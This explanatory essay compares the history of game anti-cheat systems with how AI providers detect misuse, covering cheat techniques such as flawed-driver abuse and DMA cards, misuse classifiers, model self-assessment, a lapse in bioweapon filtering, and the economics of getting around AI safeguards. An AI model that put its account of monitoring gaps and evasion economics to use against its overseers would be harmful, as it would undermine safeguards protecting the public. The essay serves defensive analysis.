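# What the history of game anti-cheat suggests about detecting misuse of AI models

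## How do anti-cheat systems and AI misuse monitoring work?

Cheating in an online game means using software or hardware to gain an advantage the game's rules forbid. Anti-cheat is the software, data analysis and staff review that a game company uses to prevent, detect and punish cheating. AI misuse means using an AI model for crime, espionage or propaganda, or breaking the provider's rules in more ordinary ways. Companies that run AI models try to notice and stop misuse, much as game companies do with cheating. Misuse that is automated or runs at scale most resembles game cheating.

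Game companies and AI companies both serve millions of strangers, most of them honest, and both face opponents who change their methods after each new defence. Game companies have been trying to stop these opponents since about 2000, while AI companies have been doing so for only a few years. Few published sources compare the two, so most parallels between them are inferences from separate evidence about each.

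### What cheats do and why they work

The security consultancy NCC Group sorts cheating software into three families. Automation programs play all or part of the game for the player. Extra-sensory perception, or ESP, puts hidden information on the screen, such as the outlines of opponents behind walls or the health and equipment of everyone nearby. The third family changes the state of the game so that a player can fly, move too fast or walk through walls. NCC Group also includes aimbots in this family, which move the player's crosshair onto an enemy and sometimes fire the weapon too.

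Cheating doesn't always require software. For example, a player can stand on a teammate's head to see over a wall and shoot from an unexpected position. Some regard this as a fair tactic and others as cheating, and the developer decides whether to allow it.

Glider was the best-known automation program, or bot, for World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game in which thousands of people share one world and advance their characters through levels by fighting monsters and completing quests. Glider kept advancing characters while their players were away from their computers, according to *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc* (2009), a summary of the lawsuit over the program by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

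All these programs exploit the way online games divide work between the client, which is the program on the player's machine, and the server, which is the company's machine that the client connects to. The two sides in the Glider lawsuit, *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc. et al* (2008), agreed on a description of this division in World of Warcraft. The server determines where each monster appears, what treasure it drops and how much damage a blow does. The client holds the graphics, the sound and some of the game's logic for spells and combat.

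Blizzard, the game's maker, controls the server but not the client, which runs on a computer whose owner can install anything and run other programs alongside the game. According to NCC Group, a cheat can alter the traffic between client and server, inject code that changes how the game's functions behave, or read and change the values that the game keeps in memory.

The obvious remedy is to move decisions off the player's machine. If a server accepts a client's message "I hit that player for 200 damage", a cheat can send the same message without firing a shot. With an authoritative server, the client sends only the fact that the player fired in a certain direction, and the server uses its own record of the weapon and everyone's position to work out whether the shot hit. The server can also limit ESP cheats by withholding the position of any opponent the player cannot see. The drawback is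 that the game feels less responsive when the client does less for itself.

Even a strict server misses some cheating. When a program aims a shot, the server receives the same kind of message as when a person aims it. Nothing in the message is false, so it breaks no rule that the server can enforce.

### One match, from launch to exit

A player might use an aimbot and an ESP cheat in Call of Duty: Warzone, a shooter published by Activision. Call of Duty's *Announcing RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™* (2021) describes the parts of Ricochet, the company's anti-cheat system.

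When the player opens the game on a PC, a kernel-level anti-cheat driver starts with it. The driver runs with the operating system's highest ordinary privileges and can inspect other programs. It monitors software that tries to interact with Warzone and reports what it finds, so the client is the first place the cheat can be detected. Client-side checks usually work like antivirus software, comparing code with the signatures of known cheats. NCC Group points out that developers need a copy of a cheat before they can write a signature for it, and they have to buy one or recover one from a suspected cheater. If the cheat's author changes the code, the developers need a new signature. Other checks look for unusual behavior by a program, such as unexpected access to the game's memory, so they can detect cheats that nobody has catalogued.

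The server is the second place where a company can look for cheating. During a match, the client sends movements and shots to the server, which computes the results, so the company has data on how each player plays. Analysts can look for players whose aim is implausibly accurate, or train a machine-learning model on matches that known cheaters played. NCC Group describes a version that uses a player's movements just before and after each shot to recognise aimbots. These methods are forms of behavioural detection, which means inferring cheating from what a user does, without inspecting the user's machine. Ricochet has a behavioural component that runs machine-learning algorithms over gameplay data from the server.

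Reports from other players are the third way to detect cheating. Someone killed by a suspicious shot can report the shooter inside the game, and support staff or volunteers can review the suspect. A human reviewer can judge that a player is cheating without knowing how the cheat works, and experienced players are good at noticing suspicious play. But reports arrive in large numbers, and some come from people who only want to make trouble for an opponent.

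When the player closes Warzone, the driver shuts down. The company still has the server data and the reports, so it can decide whether the player cheated long after the match ends.

A check on the client can find the cheat program itself. The server receives only the cheat's effects, and other players see those effects only from their own positions on the map. An ESP cheat, for example, adds information to the player's screen and may change nothing in the messages that reach the server. In that case, its only trace on the server is what the player does next, such as walking straight towards an opponent who should have been out of sight.

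### Six systems since 2000

Early anti-cheat systems scanned players' computers. Tony Ray founded Even Balance after encountering cheaters in the shooter Team Fortress Classic. In September 2000, the company announced the first test version of its program, PunkBuster, for Half-Life. Valve, Half-Life's developer, had been fighting cheats since the game came out. PunkBuster scanned the memory of each player's machine for known cheats and sent frequent status reports to the game server, which could eject the offender.

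Valve released its own system, Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC), with Counter-Strike in 2002. VAC targeted unauthorised changes to a game, whether made by an outside program or by altering the game's files. It automatically and permanently banned players with a detected cheat from all VAC-protected servers for that game.

Blizzard used Warden to detect bots and other forbidden programs in World of Warcraft, which it released in November 2004. Players in the game trade with one another, and The Register (2007) noted that bots that farm gold can severely damage such an economy. Warden had two parts. The first scanned the computer's memory and the game's files before the player logged in, and blocked the login if it found the signature of a forbidden program. The second ran during play. It requested the contents of certain parts of the game's memory from the client, and could ban the account immediately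 if they matched a known bot. Both sides in the Glider case agreed that this second part had led to bans on thousands of Glider users by 2008.

Studios can license BattlEye, an anti-cheat system from an outside supplier, instead of writing their own. MMOBomb's *Riot Addresses Concerns Regarding Valorant's Anti-Cheat System* shows that Fortnite was already using it by the time of Riot Games' Vanguard in 2020. BattlEye works at kernel level, but Rock Paper Shotgun describes it as running only while someone is playing.

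Riot built Vanguard for its shooter Valorant. Some cheats already ran in the kernel, where ordinary programs cannot detect them, and TechSpot reports that Riot gave this as its reason for putting a Vanguard driver there too. The driver loads when Windows starts, while a second component loads with Valorant. A Riot developer quoted in HotHardware's *Valorant Dev Riot Games Responds To Anger Over Invasive Vanguard Anti-Cheat System* said the driver does as little as possible and leaves most of the work to the second component. Riot banned its first Valorant cheater in April 2020, just after the closed test began.

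Activision announced Ricochet, Call of Duty's anti-cheat system, in October 2021. Neowin's *Call of Duty's new Ricochet anti-cheat solution has a kernel-level driver* reports Activision's complaint that more sophisticated cheats were getting around traditional security. The announced package combined the kernel driver, which drew most of the attention, with server data, machine learning, player reports and better account security.

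### What AI companies look for

AI misuse ranges from one person's forbidden question to operations that run for weeks. Four automated forms come closest to game cheating.

The simplest case is the scripted account network, in which one operator uses a program to run many accounts. The network is mainly a means to other ends. It spreads activity thinly across the accounts and lets the operator replace a banned one immediately.

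In an AI-run intrusion, the model does much of the work of breaking into a computer system. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected state-sponsored attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group whose activity fits public reporting on a Russian espionage unit used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild it if so. In another, criminals broke into a software supplier and took login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and novel, so they are not a guide to what is typical.

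An influence campaign uses a model to produce large amounts of persuasive material, usually under false identities. The actors in Anthropic's cases include state propaganda institutions.

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, stronger one. It has many legitimate uses, but it becomes misuse when someone collects a provider's outputs on a large scale, against its rules, to build a rival without paying for the original research. Each request may be an ordinary question about mathematics or code, but the number of requests and the sender's use of the answers break the rules.

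### One request to a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so every request passes through the provider. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them, and the developer never sees the use. Anthropic has publicly described most of the following steps, but other providers' steps may differ.

A script might send a hosted model a request for a program that tests whether a list of passwords still works. The request could come from a company's own security staff or from a thief.

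One or more misuse classifiers can first check the request. These are models that label a request, a response or a whole conversation as potentially harmful or not. They can check the request before the main model answers, and the answer before the user receives it. In a document on its compliance with the European Union's Digital Services Act, Anthropic describes running several classifiers at once, each for a specific type of harm, while the conversation continues as normal. Some classifiers stop the exchange when they detect potential harm. The main model may also refuse on its own.

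Anthropic also uses a simpler check, which compares images that users upload with a database of known child sexual abuse material, much as an anti-cheat program compares code with known cheats. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such reports between January and June. Of these, 12,614 came from database matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for material not yet in the database.

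Filters work only on the traffic that passes through them. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. For the next eleven months, it left those classifiers off for its contractors' 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

If the password request gets through and the model answers, review can continue afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses at this point. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. The model states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and whether it refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This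 takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and has the intermediate results in memory, so it only has to process the brief instruction and write a few words. Zhang and colleagues report that the method revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

The provider may still learn very little from one conversation. If the same account next asks for help sorting stolen customer records, the earlier password request looks more suspicious. So the third step compares many requests and many accounts. This requires keeping records, which some business customers do not allow. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of a tool for those customers. The tool looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise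 Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

Human investigators handle the serious cases. They also use evidence from outside the conversation, such as aliases, web addresses and other companies' published research. Anthropic's team found several clusters of criminals that seemed unconnected, each with its own tools and routines, and concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation. An account's registered owner may be a victim. In the same investigation, the attackers stole a customer's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks.

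In the last step, enforcement, the provider can refuse a request, warn the user, suspend the account or close it permanently. Banned users can appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That total includes bans for any breach of its policies, such as use from countries where it does not offer its service, so it does not measure the number of dangerous users. In the larger cases, the company also used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other firms where it thought this appropriate.

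AI misuse monitoring uses two of the three places where detection happened in the Warzone match. Most of the detection happens on the provider's servers, and user reports also contribute. Anthropic lists these reports and its own detection as two pillars. None of these steps involves scanning the user's machine.

### Four measures of a detector

The same four numbers describe how well a detector works, whether it looks for aimbots or stolen passwords. In a hypothetical game with 10,000 players, 500 cheat.

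| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaters | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Honest players | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| All players | 395 | 9,605 | 10,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of users who are cheating, or of requests that are harmful. Here it is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%.

**Recall** is the share of actual cheaters or harmful uses that the detector flags: 300 out of 500, or 60%.

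**Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are actual cheating or misuse: 300 out of 395, or about 76%.

The **false-positive rate** is the share of honest users or harmless requests that the detector flags: 95 out of 9,500, or 1%.

The last two are easy to confuse. In this game the false-positive rate is 1%, but 95 of the 395 accused players, or 24%, are innocent. That proportion would be higher if cheaters were rarer.

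Most detectors produce a score, and the company chooses the score at which it acts. A lower threshold catches more cheaters but also flags more honest players, so recall (the share of cheaters caught) means little without the false-positive rate. Applied to Claude Fable 5 at a false-positive rate of 1%, Zhang and colleagues' method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

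No real company can fill in the table this precisely, because it does not know how many cheaters it has missed. It has to use a substitute for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues use the stronger classifier's labels, so their 78% measures agreement between two detectors, and a harmful conversation that both missed would not lower it.

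## Does deeper access to the player's computer stop cheating?

A game company cannot count the cheaters it misses, but anyone can look up what cheats cost and how often they stop working. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compares both across eleven popular shooters. Cheats cost more and stopped working more often in games with stronger defences on the player's computer, and most of those defences had deep access to it. Sellers still offered cheats for all eleven games. Deeper access therefore seems to make cheating more expensive and less reliable without stopping it.

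### When the computer's owner is the attacker

Most security software protects a computer's owner from somebody else. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out that with a game cheat, the owner is the attacker. Cheaters will turn off protections, change settings or buy new hardware to get a cheat running.

Security researchers call game cheating a man-at-the-end attack. In the general form of this attack, the attacker controls all the hardware and software on the device, so defenders mostly try to slow the attacker down. Collins and colleagues argue that game cheating is a milder version. A cheat seller needs thousands of customers to install the product, and asking them all to run a modified copy of Windows would be impractical. The typical cheater therefore uses ordinary Windows, which gives the game company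 an advantage.

Windows runs ordinary programs, including games, in user mode, where each program has its own area of memory and needs permission to read another's. The core of the operating system and its drivers run in kernel mode, where they have far fewer restrictions and share one area of memory. One driver can therefore read or overwrite another's data, and a fault in one driver can crash the whole machine. That risk is one objection to running anti-cheat in kernel mode.

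Since the 64-bit version of Windows Vista, Windows has refused to load kernel drivers that lack an approved digital signature. Microsoft signs anti-cheat drivers but not cheats, so in principle the anti-cheat can inspect a cheat without the cheat being able to interfere. Collins and colleagues write that this should be enough to stop cheats if Windows' protections worked correctly and the game and its anti-cheat were well written.

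The order in which software loads matters too. When a computer starts, its built-in firmware runs first, with unrestricted access, and Windows takes over near the end. Riot Games explains that software can usually manipulate whatever loads after it. If the anti-cheat starts only with the game, a cheat can use a driver to get into the kernel beforehand and then remove that driver. This is why Riot's Vanguard loads when Windows starts.

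### How cheats moved below the operating system

The first cheats were ordinary programs that read the game's memory by methods Windows allows. According to PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat*, game companies learned to block those programs, cheat makers moved into the kernel, and the companies followed with kernel-level anti-cheat.

Cheat makers commonly get into the kernel by abusing other companies' drivers. A hardware maker writes a legitimate driver and gets it signed, and somebody later finds a flaw in it that lets unsigned code run in the kernel. Ransomware gangs use the same technique to disable security software.

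Anti-cheat developers respond by keeping lists of flawed drivers to block and by scanning the kernel for code that belongs to no properly loaded driver. Collins, Muench and Chothia, speaking at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, gave four examples of flawed drivers that criminals had used in malware campaigns. Several anti-cheat systems blocked all four. Their talk, *Watching the Watchers*, concluded that cheats and anti-cheats develop faster than malware and the products that companies buy to stop it. But a list can't block a flawed driver that nobody has added to it, and thorough scanning slows the game down.

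Cheaters then turned to hardware. A direct memory access (DMA) card plugs into the computer and reads its memory without going through the processor or Windows, so anti-cheat that looks for suspicious software may find nothing. The main defence is the IOMMU, a component that controls which parts of memory each device can reach. Anti-cheat systems also check the identity of every connected device, but the makers of cheating cards disguise them as harmless devices, such as network cards.

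In December 2025, Riot Games disclosed a flaw in this defence. On some motherboards, the firmware reported that memory protection was on even though the IOMMU had not started properly. For a few seconds during start-up, a card could insert code that Vanguard might never find. Four large manufacturers published security advisories, and Riot said that Vanguard would stop some players from launching Valorant until they updated their firmware. According to Riot, the flaw would have defeated every game company's existing defences against these cards.

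Some cards apparently kept working by being disguised as storage drives, until another Vanguard update blocked them in May 2026. Riot then joked that their owners had "a brand new $6k paperweight". After some players accused it of destroying hardware, Riot said it had only enforced the IOMMU on accounts it had identified as using such cards. Boukneter (2026), in *Riot responds to cheating claims about Vanguard blocking DMA devices*, reports that a card may work again outside Riot's games if its owner turns the IOMMU off.

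A hypervisor is software that runs beneath an operating system and controls what that system can reach. A cheat in a hypervisor could read the game's memory from below the kernel. In 2024, Collins and colleagues thought this impractical for most players, because modern games need powerful graphics cards that standard hardware cannot fully share with a virtual machine. In their Black Hat talk a year later, they called the hypervisor the next battleground.

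Cheat makers have found a way around each new defence so far, but the later cheats are harder to make or use. Players can simply download a program that reads the game's memory. Kernel cheats depend on a supply of flawed drivers, and hardware cheats require the player to buy and install a card. If deeper defences work at all, they should raise the price of cheats.

### Fourteen tests and eighty shops

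Collins and colleagues tested the anti-cheat systems of eleven player-versus-player PC shooters between September and December 2023. Four had defences in user mode, six had kernel-level anti-cheat that started with the game, and Valorant had Vanguard, which ran in the kernel from boot. The researchers used Battlefield 1, one of the user-mode games, as a control because it had no separate anti-cheat on the client.

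They decided against buying cheats and running them in live matches, for ethical reasons. Instead, they wrote 14 tests, most of which imitated something that a cheat or its developer has to do:

- Two tests examined how the company recognises a banned player, by account or by the serial numbers of the computer's parts.
- Four tampered with the game. One changed its files, and the other three inserted harmless code into the running program in different ways.
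- Four concerned the work of developing a cheat. They checked whether the game's code was scrambled, whether an analyst could attach a tool to the running game, and whether the anti-cheat reacted to two well-known analysis programs.
- Four concerned the kernel. They checked whether the game would run while Windows accepted unsigned drivers or while a flawed driver was loaded, and whether the anti-cheat noticed harmless code placed in the kernel during or before play.

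The researchers ran the tests both in the game's menu and during matches, and waited up to two full matches for a reaction. They then sorted the games into three divisions based on punishment as well as detection, since a ban hurts a cheater more than a crash does.

To study the market, they found 80 websites that sold cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. These were professional shops with subscriptions, card payments and customer reviews. A month's access cost between $10 and $240. Nobody outside the business knows its sales, so the researchers estimated each site's revenue with a simple formula:

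monthly revenue = monthly visits × share of visitors who buy × average monthly price

The revenue estimates use a standard range for online shops, in which 0.7% to 4% of visits lead to a purchase. One site, Sky Cheats, had 197,463 visits a month and an average price of $92.43, which gives revenue of about $128,000 to $730,000 a month. The estimated total for all 80 sites is $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, from 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month.

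The top of that range is almost six times the bottom, entirely because of the uncertainty about how many visitors buy. The estimate may be low. Payment records from a lawsuit showed that a site called Veteran Cheats sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months, while the formula gave 3,699 at most. The estimate also leaves out Asian sites and cheats sold through forums. Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) calls cheating a billion-dollar market, though Epic supplies anti-cheat software and has a reason to stress the size of the problem.

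The researchers collected cheat prices for individual games from 21 of the sites. They also followed the status pages of nine sites for 37 days. These pages show customers whether each cheat is working, under repair or at higher risk of detection. A cheat's uptime is the share of time it was working.

| Game | Deepest access | Rank | Mean uptime | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from boot | 1.1 | 50% | 17 |
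| Fortnite | Kernel | 1.2 | 69.8% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 2.1 | 87.7% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 2.2 | 83.3% | 16 |
| The Finals | Kernel | 2.3 | 83.4% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 2.4 | 73.8% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 2.5 | 77.2% | 25 |
| Warzone | Kernel | 2.6 | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 3.1 | 86.2% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 3.1 | 100% | 1 |
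| Battlefield 1 | User mode | 3.2 | 98.0% | 3 |

Cheats tended to be more expensive for games with stronger anti-cheat, with a correlation of 0.948 between the anti-cheat's strength and the average price of cheats. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line increase, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Cheats also tended to work less of the time where the anti-cheat was stronger, with a correlation of −0.765 between strength and uptime. A game's popularity had almost no correlation with price (−0.101), which counts against the idea that sellers charge more just because they have more potential customers.

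### How much the correlations prove

The correlation with price is strong even with only eleven games, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.99 by the usual formula. The correlation with uptime is much less certain, with an interval of about −0.94 to −0.31. Both intervals assume the games are independent of each other, but three of them use Easy Anti-Cheat and two use Valve Anti-Cheat.

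The uptime figures in the table also call for caution because, among the six games in the middle division, cheats tended to work more often in the better defended games. Cheats for Battlefield 2042, the best defended of the six, worked 87.7% of the time, while cheats for Warzone, the worst defended, worked 72.4%. The overall correlation therefore depends on the two games at the top and the three at the bottom, and the figure for Team Fortress 2 comes from a single cheat.

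Sellers also report the uptime figures themselves. They have a reason to exaggerate, although a seller who calls a detected cheat safe will soon have banned customers and bad reviews. An ordinary game update can also take a cheat offline by moving the data it reads, so a company that updates its game often might cause downtime even with weak anti-cheat.

The timing of updates to The Finals gives better evidence of cause and effect. Half the cheats the researchers were following went offline within a day of one update. A few days later, another update changed anti-cheat policy, and five cheats went offline, but all five returned within two to seven days.

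The tests also covered only part of each company's defence. Collins and colleagues excluded behavioural detection on the server, and their home-made tests could not trigger a scan for the signatures of known cheats, so the ranking may understate Counter-Strike 2's protection. The omission could also distort the main result, because if companies with strong client defences also have good server-side detection, the effect of both would be attributed to the client.

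The study is stronger evidence for the value of strong client defences than for kernel access in particular. Mean cheat uptime was about 90% across the four user-mode games, 79% across the six with ordinary kernel-level anti-cheat, and 50% for the one game whose anti-cheat loaded at boot. But Overwatch 2, which had no kernel access, ranked above Apex Legends and Warzone, which did. Warzone's system, Ricochet, detected none of the kernel tests and was slow to ban anyone. Overwatch 2 banned accounts for simple attempts to insert code, and a banned player needed a new phone number to open another account. Kernel access lets a company look for more things, but the company still has to build the checks and punish the cheating it detects.

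The average uptime may not matter much to cheaters. In ten of the eleven games, all but Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked for the whole period. The average Valorant cheat was down half the time, but a customer who read the reviews and paid for the right product could have cheated for all 37 days, at least according to the sellers.

### Defences that make cheats harder to sell

The Black Hat talk described several defences that the 2024 tests had not examined, including varying the game itself. A cheat needs the location in memory of values such as a player's health. That location is normally the same for everyone with the same version of the game, so a cheat developer finds it once and sells the cheat to thousands of customers.

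In the system described in the talk, each player starts with the same basic build and then receives an individual patch that moves the values, changes how the game encrypts them and reshuffles the code. The company repeats this at fairly regular intervals. A cheat developer must either make a separate cheat for every build or write one that can find its targets on its own. Collins and colleagues say that both options are time-consuming and that the second is also hard. The defence aims to make selling cheats less profitable, because a developer can no longer do the work once and sell it to everybody.

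Another defence hides the information that ESP cheats need. Vanguard gives Valorant a second map of its memory that includes values such as enemy positions, and switches approved parts of the game to this map when they run. Any other program that reads Valorant's memory gets the ordinary map, where those values are missing.

Vanguard also detects cheats that are already in the kernel. It blocks code from running in the areas of memory where cheats usually place theirs, so a cheat causes an error as soon as it tries to run, and Vanguard catches the error. To do this, Vanguard has to suppress part of Windows' own protection against changes to the kernel. The speakers still concluded that a computer is safest when somebody is playing Fortnite or Valorant on it.

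### Hardware requirements in 2026

Game companies have also started to require security features built into the computer. Secure Boot allows only trusted software to load during start-up. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that helps verify how the computer started. A cheat can make the player's computer falsely report that both are in order, so some companies now use remote attestation, in which an outside server checks the evidence.

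Call of Duty has tightened its rules in stages. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) made TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot compulsory for Warzone. According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026), from June 2026 PCs that fail a check through Microsoft's servers go into a separate pool of players, where each game offers only one type of match. For the newer Modern Warfare 4, Activision's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 and Secure Boot for Call of Duty* excludes PCs without these features from every online mode.

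Riot has used the same features to reduce its access. Vanguard no longer has to load at boot if the PC runs a recent version of Windows 11 with Secure Boot, a TPM, the IOMMU and two other protections turned on. Windows now keeps a record of every driver loaded since start-up, which Vanguard can check when the game launches. TweakTown's *Vanguard no longer has to run at startup* reports that about 35% of Riot's players already met the conditions, while about 3% had hardware too old to qualify.

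Microsoft is making such checks easier for any program. *Windows 11 Will Soon Grade Your PC's Security* (Fowler, 2026) describes a single pass-or-fail security grade that applications will be able to read. Microsoft is testing the grade now, and TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) says a broader release isn't planned until 2027.

Electronic Arts (EA), the publisher of Battlefield 6, reports the share of the game's matches that at least one cheater spoiled, which gives a rare view of how cheating changes when such defences change. This estimate includes suspects whom EA lacks the evidence to punish. EA put the share between 2.0% and 3.1% in December 2025. It had reached 5.61% by 11 May 2026, according to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) metrics for that month.

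On 12 May, EA turned on several new defences that it had held back for the start of ranked play. Within a week the rate fell to 3.14%. Most cheat developers then switched to faking TPM compliance, which bypassed some of the new defences. By the end of the month the rate had risen to 5.09%, so about four fifths of the improvement had disappeared in twelve days.

EA had known about the faking but tolerated it because faulty motherboards made some honest players fail the same check. This allowance covered only about 1.24% of active accounts, but cheat developers still exploited it.

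The same report shows a weakness in uptime as a measure. EA was tracking 110 cheat programs, devices, sellers and related communities, and 101 of them were reporting failures, detections or downtime, yet the share of spoiled matches was nearly as high as before the new defences. The count gives an operation with ten customers the same weight as one with ten thousand, and a cheat that fails may be working again within days.

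EA began to enforce the TPM requirement strictly on 28 August, after working with manufacturers on the faults. It is hard to tell how much this has helped. *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 4.64% at the start of August to 2.89% on the 25th, three days before strict enforcement began, then rose to 3.24% by the end of the month.

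EA had also changed its measure. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) update for August explains that players reporting highly skilled but honest opponents had inflated the old figure. Some of the apparent rise since December may therefore not be real, though the sharp fall and recovery in May fit the dates when EA and the cheat developers changed their methods.

Counts of blocked cheating attempts don't show whether deeper access stops cheating either, because they rise both when detection improves and when more people try to cheat. EA reported 580,389 blocked attempts in December 2025 and 218,695 in May 2026. The figure for September, the first full month of strict enforcement, was 439,945 (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*).

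### What carries over to AI models

Almost none of this contest exists for a hosted AI model. A game company has to put valuable information, such as the positions of opponents, on a machine that a cheater controls. With a hosted model, only the answer reaches the user's machine, so even complete control of a PC, down to the firmware, doesn't let a user turn off a misuse classifier. Coding tools such as Claude Code do run partly on the user's machine, but they send their requests to a model that does not. (An open-weight model running on a user's own computer is another matter.)

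So AI companies have little reason to copy kernel drivers or hardware checks, at least to protect the model itself. Like a game company with an authoritative server, they still have to deal with valid requests sent for a bad purpose.

The way Collins and colleagues judged defences may be more useful than asking whether anyone has ever got past them. All eleven anti-cheat systems have been beaten, but the price and reliability of the cheats still distinguish Valorant's system from Battlefield 1's. An AI provider could similarly measure how many hours a skilled tester needs to obtain a forbidden answer, how often the method then works, and how many days pass before the provider stops it. This is an inference from the game evidence, since Collins and colleagues did not study AI.

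Prices for ways around AI safeguards would probably be harder to collect than prices for game cheats. Selling game cheats is legal in most countries, so sellers advertise openly and publish status pages. Someone who sells criminals a way around an AI company's safeguards has more reason to keep quiet. The company might have to estimate the price by paying people to try to get around its safeguards.

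How reliable a safeguard needs to be would also depend on the kind of misuse. A cheater wants the cheat to work every evening, so a week of downtime is a real loss, as it would be for an influence campaign or a distillation effort, which needs many answers. But the criminals in Anthropic's report who broke into a software supplier needed only about 34 hours, and for the most dangerous requests one success may be enough. A safeguard that failed for two days and worked for the rest of the month would have very good reliability figures, but it would not have stopped those criminals.

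A higher price would probably not deter a well-funded abuser. The most expensive cheats in the 2024 study cost $240 a month, or $2,880 a year, and people paid such prices to win at a video game. If Riot's joke was roughly accurate, some also spent $6,000 on hardware. A state espionage unit has a far larger budget and expects far more in return. A company that copies a rival's model through distillation compares the cost with that of doing the research itself. A 24-fold price increase, equal to the gap between the cheapest and most expensive game cheats, might deter a bored teenager or a small-time fraudster but make no difference to the espionage unit or the company.

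It also matters whether the abuser has to spend money once or repeatedly. If one method works for everybody, its developer can spend heavily on it and still sell it cheaply, as cheat sellers do. The individual game builds in the Black Hat talk were meant to prevent this. An AI provider might get a similar effect if a method that worked on one account failed on the next, or if every additional thousand requests carried a new risk of losing access. That could make large-scale distillation too expensive even for a rich company, but it would do little against a spy agency that needs only a few good answers.

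## What does closer monitoring cost users?

Everyone who plays Valorant on a PC has to run Vanguard, and most of them have never cheated, so the harms of its deep access fall mostly on honest players. They lose some privacy, a flaw in the anti-cheat can expose their computers to attack, and some can't play at all. AI companies can monitor for misuse without inspecting users' computers, but they increasingly want to keep conversations that business customers expected them to delete.

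### How closely anti-cheat resembles a rootkit

A rootkit is malware that gives an attacker unauthorised access to a computer while staying hidden. Critics of kernel-level anti-cheat often call it a rootkit, and Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, examined whether the label fits. They took seven properties of rootkits from research on malware:

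- **Evasion:** the program hides from other software or deceives it.
- **Virtualisation:** it disguises its own code so that analysts struggle to read it.
- **Time of execution:** it starts with the operating system or earlier.
- **Remote access:** somebody elsewhere can control the computer through it.
- **Information exfiltration:** it sends data about the computer to somebody else.
- **Network manipulation:** it hides or alters network traffic.
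- **Removability:** it is hard to remove completely.

Each property earned one point, and a program with four or more counted as "rootkit-like". Dorner and Klausner applied the scale to BattlEye, Easy Anti-Cheat, Vanguard and FACEIT Anti-Cheat, the last from a company that runs its own ranked matches for games such as Counter-Strike. They relied on published analyses by security researchers and cheat developers, and gave a point only where the evidence was clear. For comparison, they scored Flame, a rootkit that the security company Kaspersky Lab detected in the Middle East in 2012.

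| Property | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard | Flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virtualisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Time of execution | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Remote access | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Information exfiltration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network manipulation | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Removability | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
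| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **5** | **4** | **5** |

Dorner and Klausner concluded that FACEIT and Vanguard resemble rootkits and raise severe concerns about privacy and malicious abuse. They also had doubts about some practices of the other two systems they examined.

The totals are a poor guide to danger, though. FACEIT scores the same as Flame, but Flame let its operators control the computer and manipulate its network traffic, and FACEIT does neither. FACEIT matches Flame's total because it gets points that Flame doesn't for disguising its code and starting at boot. It also gets a point for being hard to remove, mainly because it lacks instructions for removing it completely. All four anti-cheat systems disguise their code, so that property doesn't help distinguish the better ones from the worse, and without it Vanguard would fall below the threshold.

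The scale also leaves out consent and purpose. Vanguard received its point for evasion partly because it hides areas of memory from other programs. The same feature keeps enemy positions away from ESP cheats, and Collins and colleagues described it as a strength. The two groups of researchers agree about what Vanguard does, but Collins and colleagues assessed whether it stops cheats, while the other group assessed whether malware does something similar.

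Vanguard has also changed since the study. It no longer has to load at boot on PCs that meet the conditions Riot set in 2026, so it would score three on those PCs.

### What anti-cheat companies learn about a player

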